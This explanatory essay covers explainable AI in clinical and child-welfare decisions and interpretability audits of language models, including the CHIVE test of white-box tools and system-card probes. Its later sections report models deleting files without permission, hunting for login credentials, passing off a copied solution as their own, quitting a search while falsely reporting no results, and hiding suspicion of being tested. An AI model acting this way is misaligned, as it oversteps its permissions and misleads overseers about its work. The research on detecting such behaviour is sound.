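The clinicians were not treating patients during the study, so even this evidence may not show how they would use the explanations in practice. Thinking aloud may also have made them examine the explanations more closely, an effect Buçinca and colleagues suspected in their food experiments. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that hospitals have more readily accepted systems that warn of possible sepsis. Those systems help staff decide which patients to see first, and a doctor who distrusts a warning can ignore it.

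### What observers saw in Thai clinics

Sometimes the main obstacle lies outside the decision. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand who were using an AI from Google to look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The nurses had previously sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist, which could take up to ten weeks. The AI was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

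MIT Technology Review reports in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images in practice. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to refuse poor ones, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated nurses who could see no sign of disease in the photograph, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

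The AI made no diagnosis from these images, so no explanation of a diagnosis could have helped. Nurses could have benefited from information such as whether the problem was the lighting, the focus or the patient's eye, and whether another photograph was likely to work.

Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, writes that the researchers responded by having eye specialists review rejected images alongside patients' medical records, instead of the clinic automatically referring these patients. She adds that when the AI did give a result, nurses could identify the disease on the spot and refer patients sooner.

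A later study of the system in Thailand's national screening programme, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients and found an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. This is compatible with the earlier difficulties, since an AI can be accurate on the images it can read even when the clinic does not run smoothly.

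### What child welfare workers know and the score leaves out

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given each report a risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes how the tool condenses hundreds of items from public records, such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare services and the courts, into one number. Workers can look up these records themselves and also hear what the caller says. The county introduced the score for cases where the call leaves the risk unclear. Workers are strongly encouraged to investigate reports with the highest scores.

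Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed workers at the agency and observed them on the job. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), which summarizes the results, reports that workers had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool or how to work with it. They were also unsure how to combine its prediction of long-term risk with their own judgement of whether a child was safe now.

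A list of feature scores would not settle that question. For example, a caller might describe a child with a fresh injury in a family with no record. The score might be low, and an explanation could correctly attribute this to the lack of earlier reports. The worker would still need to know that the score does not reflect the injury and that it concerns the coming months or years, not tonight. Training or a note on the screen could explain this once for all cases.

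In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For 17 months, a computer randomly determined whether a team could see a family's score. The trial covered 4,681 children and about 170 workers.

The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, 15 meant 14%, and 20 meant 48%. Workers knew what information the model used and what it predicted, and their training included examples of when to go against it. The tool did not explain why a particular child's score was high or low.

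Even so, showing teams the score appears to have helped. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see it. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Teams investigated about the same share of reports as before, roughly 30%, but chose different families, and more of the children they investigated later turned out to be at risk of harm.

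The evidence that health improved is promising but not firm. The result for the index only just reached statistical significance. The researchers had specified its six parts in advance but chose how to combine them later. Several parts showed significant reductions only in an unplanned analysis of children from the first year.

The teams consulted the score in at least 73% of cases where they could, but they did not simply follow it. The trial did not lead to more investigations of children with high scores, and the teams' notes suggest that they talked more about things that complemented the score, such as the family's structure and what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers some effort in piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time to consider the new allegation. The gains were concentrated in complex cases, including those where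 workers expressed uncertainty.

The contrast with Allegheny County suggests that it helps to explain a tool's purpose and inputs before people start using it. The evidence is indirect because the two agencies differed in other ways. Teams in Colorado discussed each case, whereas the Allegheny research concerned hotline workers and their supervisors. The trial also did not vary the training.

### Why few live trials vary the explanation

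The Colorado trial compared a score with no score, and MASAI compared AI-supported screening with ordinary screening. Trials conducted during real work that give some professionals an explanation and others only the advice are very hard to find, even among studies from 2025 and 2026.

Recent studies that do vary the explanation were done outside real practice. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) compared explained and unexplained predictions of sepsis, but its 292 participants only read about a fictitious tool in a written scenario. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) has a stronger design. Clinicians chose insulin doses first on their own, then with the AI's dose, and then with an explanation as well. In ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced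 the explanation with a faulty one, made by shuffling the features and their scores. The faulty explanation works like a placebo, but ten cases are too few to measure a small effect.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) interviewed Australian clinicians about how they interpret alerts that come with explanations and how they respond when two methods give different reasons for the same prediction. It notes that evidence on such tools in real practice is limited.

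*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), which drew on observation and interviews at an agency, similarly criticises research on people and AI in general for consisting mostly of isolated trials in laboratories or on crowdsourcing sites. It argues that time limits, scarce resources and organisational pressure shape how people carry out a decision, so researchers have to spend time in the workplace to understand the process.

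The gap probably exists partly because the trials needed are so large. In Colorado, a trial with 4,681 children was barely large enough to detect the benefit of having a score at all. If an explanation added another 0.025 standard deviations, half the score's own benefit, a trial of the same design would need about 37,000 children to have an 80% chance of detecting the addition. That would take the same county about eleven years.

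A trial could be much smaller if it measured decisions instead of health. Researchers could record whether an explanation changes which families a team investigates, how long the discussion takes, and how often the team goes against a score that later proves wrong. They would learn less about whether children are safer. But agencies and hospitals that already use such software could run the comparison cheaply by showing the explanation for a random half of cases, as the Colorado system did with the score.

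## From behaviours planted by researchers to behaviours that arise by themselves

Auditing games use implanted behaviours so that researchers know the right answer, which they rarely know when an ordinary language model misbehaves. But implanted behaviours may make interpretability tools look better than they are. Researchers usually implant a behaviour by training a finished model further on data about a single subject, which is called *narrow fine-tuning*. Companies train general-purpose models on far more varied data, and the models' faults arise as side effects. If narrow fine-tuning leaves unusual marks in a model's activations, a tool can succeed in an auditing game by detecting those marks and still find nothing useful in an ordinary model.

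### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such marks in 33 fine-tuned models. Some had learned false facts or bad financial advice, and others hid a secret word. The researchers gave each model, and the original it came from, the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They then compared activations at each of the first five tokens:

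*d* = average of (*a*ₜ − *a*ₒ)

Here *a*ₜ is the fine-tuned model's activation and *a*ₒ is the original's at the same point. The web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, yet *d* often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. One model had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers. When the researchers translated *d* into words the model associated with it, these included "cat" and "kitty". When they added *d* to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cats.

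An AI agent that received these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. It did over 30 times better on specific details, which suggests that the other agents found almost none.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting, in which the model learned to represent the subject shared by all the training examples, whatever the input. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. Designers of auditing games may therefore have to choose between a realistic target and one that reliably has the behaviour.

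A tool's training data can also give it an advantage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the game built by Marks and colleagues, agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents about graders' biases. A fault that arises by itself usually has no documents describing it for a tool to train on.

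Because of these advantages, success in a game may not carry over to an ordinary model. Even with them, not every audit is easy, since white-box tools helped little on most of AuditBench's targets.

### How CHIVE finds unplanned behaviours

In August 2026 Karvonen and colleagues tested three white-box tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They found these with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system that works in four steps:

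1. **Sample.** The target model answers 4,714 prompts 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags any unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
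3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes. It runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments, some of them to rule out other causes.
4. **Verify.** A language model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, from 1 to 10. Investigations that score below 8 don't enter the test.

In one investigation, Google's open model Gemma 3 had to explain a program with a function that produces random numbers. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

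The programmer had named the inputs "max" and "min", and Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made it in only 1 of 30. With "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%. The rate was still about 93% without the rest of the program, so the surrounding code wasn't the cause. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of the arithmetic.

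An investigation like this costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models. Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits in their test, because the agent's written explanation may be partly wrong or leave out other causes.

### Can a tool help predict the effect of an edit?

The researchers took up to four claims from each investigation, each predicting that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. After they removed claims that were vague, confounded or hard to reproduce, 1,294 remained for Gemma.

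An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. This tests simulatability, with an AI agent as the user. Some agents saw only the conversation, as a baseline similar to the AI-only comparison in experiments with people. Others could also make up to five calls to a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in short passages of text. The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games.

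The part of a natural-language autoencoder that writes the passage is the *verbaliser*, *V*, and the part that tries to recover the activation *a* from it is the *reconstructor*, *R*. Training reduces the average error:

‖*a* − *R*(*V*(*a*))‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbaliser and the reconstructor on summaries of text, because the verbaliser otherwise writes nonsense. After full training, the reconstructor can recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations from the verbaliser's passages.

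Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the passages for false claims and found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable.

Karvonen and colleagues used the AUC, as in the anaesthesia study, to score how well the agents told true claims from false ones. They also repeated the test with agents built on models from two other companies.

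| Information available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation alone, and two of them made Gemini much worse.

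The researchers tried several ways to overturn this result, but none worked. They varied the number of tool calls allowed from 2 to 10, and the number of tokens they returned information for at a time from 16 to 64. With Opus, the score changes ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions and settings for each tool. For short conversations, they gave the agent the autoencoder's passage for every token, so it didn't have to choose where to look.

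The tools also failed on a second target, Qwen3-8B, with and without visible reasoning. Restoring the claims the researchers had filtered out did not change the conclusion.

### Why the tools didn't help

The agents did use what the tools returned. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the claims where the edit mattered and 10% of the claims where it didn't. More than four-fifths of these changes were towards predicting no effect.

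| Actual effect of the edit | Correct with conversation only | Correct with natural-language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the behaviour | 73% | 63% |
| Little or no effect | 74% | 81% |

The gain on one group of claims roughly offset the loss on the other, and overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The same tool would have looked helpful in a test with mostly ineffective edits.

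Sometimes a passage helped, as with the random-number function. The autoencoder described the model as generating a number between "min" and "max", and Karvonen and colleagues say this helped the agent see that the names were misleading.

In another case, the autoencoder's passages misled the agent. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the passages described listing famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default setting would make no difference. Without the passages, the agent had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting and had answered correctly.

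The tools nearly always described both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, and found that the autoencoder's passages explicitly stated the cause for only three (0.6%). Checking the passages for every token, including those the agent had not requested, raised this to 1.2%.

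A loan officer would have the same difficulty with an explanation that mentioned high debt and a refusal. The officer could already see both, and still would not know whether a smaller debt would have led to approval.

Weaker hints were common, but they mostly repeated what the agent could read in the conversation. At least one supporting hint appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding the hints to a prediction based on the conversation alone improved the score by only 0.001.

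It is unclear whether better tools could solve this. The activations may not contain the causal link, in which case researchers would have to study the model's weights or the paths that information takes through it. Or the activations may contain the link, but current tools don't reveal it. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that agents may need better scaffolding, which made a large difference in AuditBench.

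### Thinking of a cause and testing it

The contrast with auditing games may be partly due to how easy the cause is to spot, and not only to the origin of the behaviour. A model with an implanted behaviour often has something out of place in its activations. If it is hiding a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. When a behaviour arises by itself, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing stands out.

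But the two kinds of test also give the agent different tasks, since it has to come up with a hypothesis in a game and judge one it is given in the CHIVE test. A tool could be good for the first task and useless for the second. Having agents predict the effects of prompt edits on models with implanted behaviours would help separate the two explanations.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors need much help thinking of hypotheses. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every combination of model and case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

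This result probably overstates how easy the cases were. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and may have picked out the relevant details without meaning to. An auditor with five plausible guesses also has to decide which to investigate first. Still, the result shows why a tool's suggestion is more impressive if the auditor has first recorded what a reader would guess without the tool.

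### Explanations that models learn to give

The researchers also used CHIVE's experiments to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether a given edit would have changed their own behaviour. On new cases, both models were nearly as accurate as Opus reading the same conversations.

This did not require the models to have special access to their own workings. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, Qwen predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself, and vice versa.

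After the same Qwen models were trained to write full explanations, their explanations helped weaker language models predict what the target would do but made stronger ones less accurate. The explanations named specific causes confidently and were often wrong. Weaker models benefited from having any lead, while stronger models could already work out much of the answer from the conversation, so a wrong explanation could reduce their accuracy more.

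### Interpretability evidence in system cards

Many AI companies publish a safety report, called a *system card*, when they release a model. Anthropic's system cards use the kinds of tools that failed in the CHIVE test. Three of the four researchers behind that test work at Anthropic and also helped develop the natural-language autoencoder, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

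In a post about the research, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the tools may still be useful in system cards. Their test is a proxy task, because anyone who can query a model can check the answer by trying the edit. Auditors mostly need these tools when they can't check this way, for example to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. The behaviours in system cards also tend to be more sophisticated than a mistake about a random-number function, and a plan to fool a grader, for example, might be represented more clearly in the activations.

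System cards also often report what a model represented rather than what caused its behaviour, but the distinction can be hard to maintain. A report that a model regarded bypassing a restriction as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected the restriction. Karvonen and colleagues say that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. They also say that most case studies in system cards don't show what a reader could have concluded from the conversation alone.

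Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a case in which Mythos 5 was asked to search a collection of documents thoroughly for a survey. It made one search, declared that there were no relevant papers and stopped. The natural-language autoencoder's passages for the model's final message mentioned an exhausted token budget, although a counter in the conversation showed 2.43 million tokens remaining. Anthropic suggests that the model stopped partly because of a mistaken association with running out of tokens.

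The passages add information here, because the model's own text did not include this reason. But the counter had already brought token budgets into the conversation, so the passages might reflect that topic without revealing the model's motive. They also come from the message in which the model stopped, so they may describe the decision to stop rather than its cause. Another language model that read only the conversation might have suggested the same explanation, since language models often stop early because they run out of space.

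An investigator could use CHIVE's method to test the budget explanation. They could remove the counter, or add a sentence saying that the budget was ample, and run the task 30 times with each version. If the model then searched properly, the explanation would be much stronger. It would also help to know how often the same phrases appear when the model finishes its work. According to the system card, the autoencoder can hallucinate, and its passages show associations without establishing that the model acted on them.

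### What changing the activations can add

An auditor can also look for causes by steering the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports experiments on programming sessions in which an earlier version of the model had taken destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers stopped each session just before the destructive action, changed the model's activations and let the model continue.

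Steering towards calm emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or caution had the opposite effect. Few people would have guessed this from reading the sessions.

In another experiment, a feature's label was misleading. The model had searched a computer's memory for login details it had not received, and a sparse autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Both weakening and strengthening this feature reduced the search, although an auditor might expect from the label that strengthening it would make the behaviour worse. The model did the task by ordinary means when the feature was weaker, and more often noticed the danger and refused when it was stronger.

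Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow steering, which changes activations, in their test because it would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. Their negative result therefore applies only to tools that read activations.

### From research settings to working products

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made. They see simplified experiments as one obstacle. Many studies use small models and examine how a model chooses a single next token, and their findings may not transfer to the long answers people use models to write.

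They also criticise weak comparisons, citing a benchmark in which changing the prompt or fine-tuning the model often controlled its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Even a method that works can be hard to adopt, because it requires specialist knowledge and access to the model's weights. A bank that pays to use another company's model usually can't read the model's activations.

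CHIVE meets some of the standards proposed by Orgad and colleagues, since it uses real prompts and compares each tool with a simple alternative. But the models it tested were smaller than the leading ones, and it normally cut their answers off at 500 tokens. Its task, predicting the effect of an edit, also isn't a practical decision.

An example with a clearer practical result comes from the development of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the natural-language autoencoder showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it began to answer. In one conversation, this representation appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

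The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The tool had helped diagnose a real fault, and the evidence for the diagnosis didn't depend on the tool being right. The tool may not have been essential, though. This was one of the four cases in which Karvonen and colleagues asked older models to guess the cause, and Claude Opus 4.1 named the cause first in nine out of ten attempts.

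Anthropic has also used simpler tools on a much larger scale. A *probe* is a small classifier that checks a model's activations for one property, such as dishonesty. During most of the later training of Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript. Claude sorted the highest-scoring transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that this process revealed.

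The probes worked as filters, but their labels did not always predict what reviewers would find. A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had copied a reference solution from a project's history and presented the result as its own work. An auditor would have learned little from the label alone, but reviewers could still use the flag to find the transcript.

These were training transcripts, and conversations with users may differ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used transcripts of real use to test whether the natural-language autoencoder could detect when Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated. They generated passages for 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any passage indicated this suspicion.

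The method flagged 2 of 50 programming sessions from inside Anthropic. Both were about designing evaluations, so the passages probably reflected the subject rather than a suspicion. With only 50 sessions, the true rate of such flags could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. At the observed rate of 4%, a company that checked a million similar conversations would have about 40,000 flags to review. Computer-aided detection in mammography had a similar problem, because nearly all the cases it examined were healthy.

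The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But it also missed suspicions that the model had stated openly. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the text did. Even passages for tokens right beside a written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the results to compare groups of transcripts, not to measure how strongly a model believes it is being tested.
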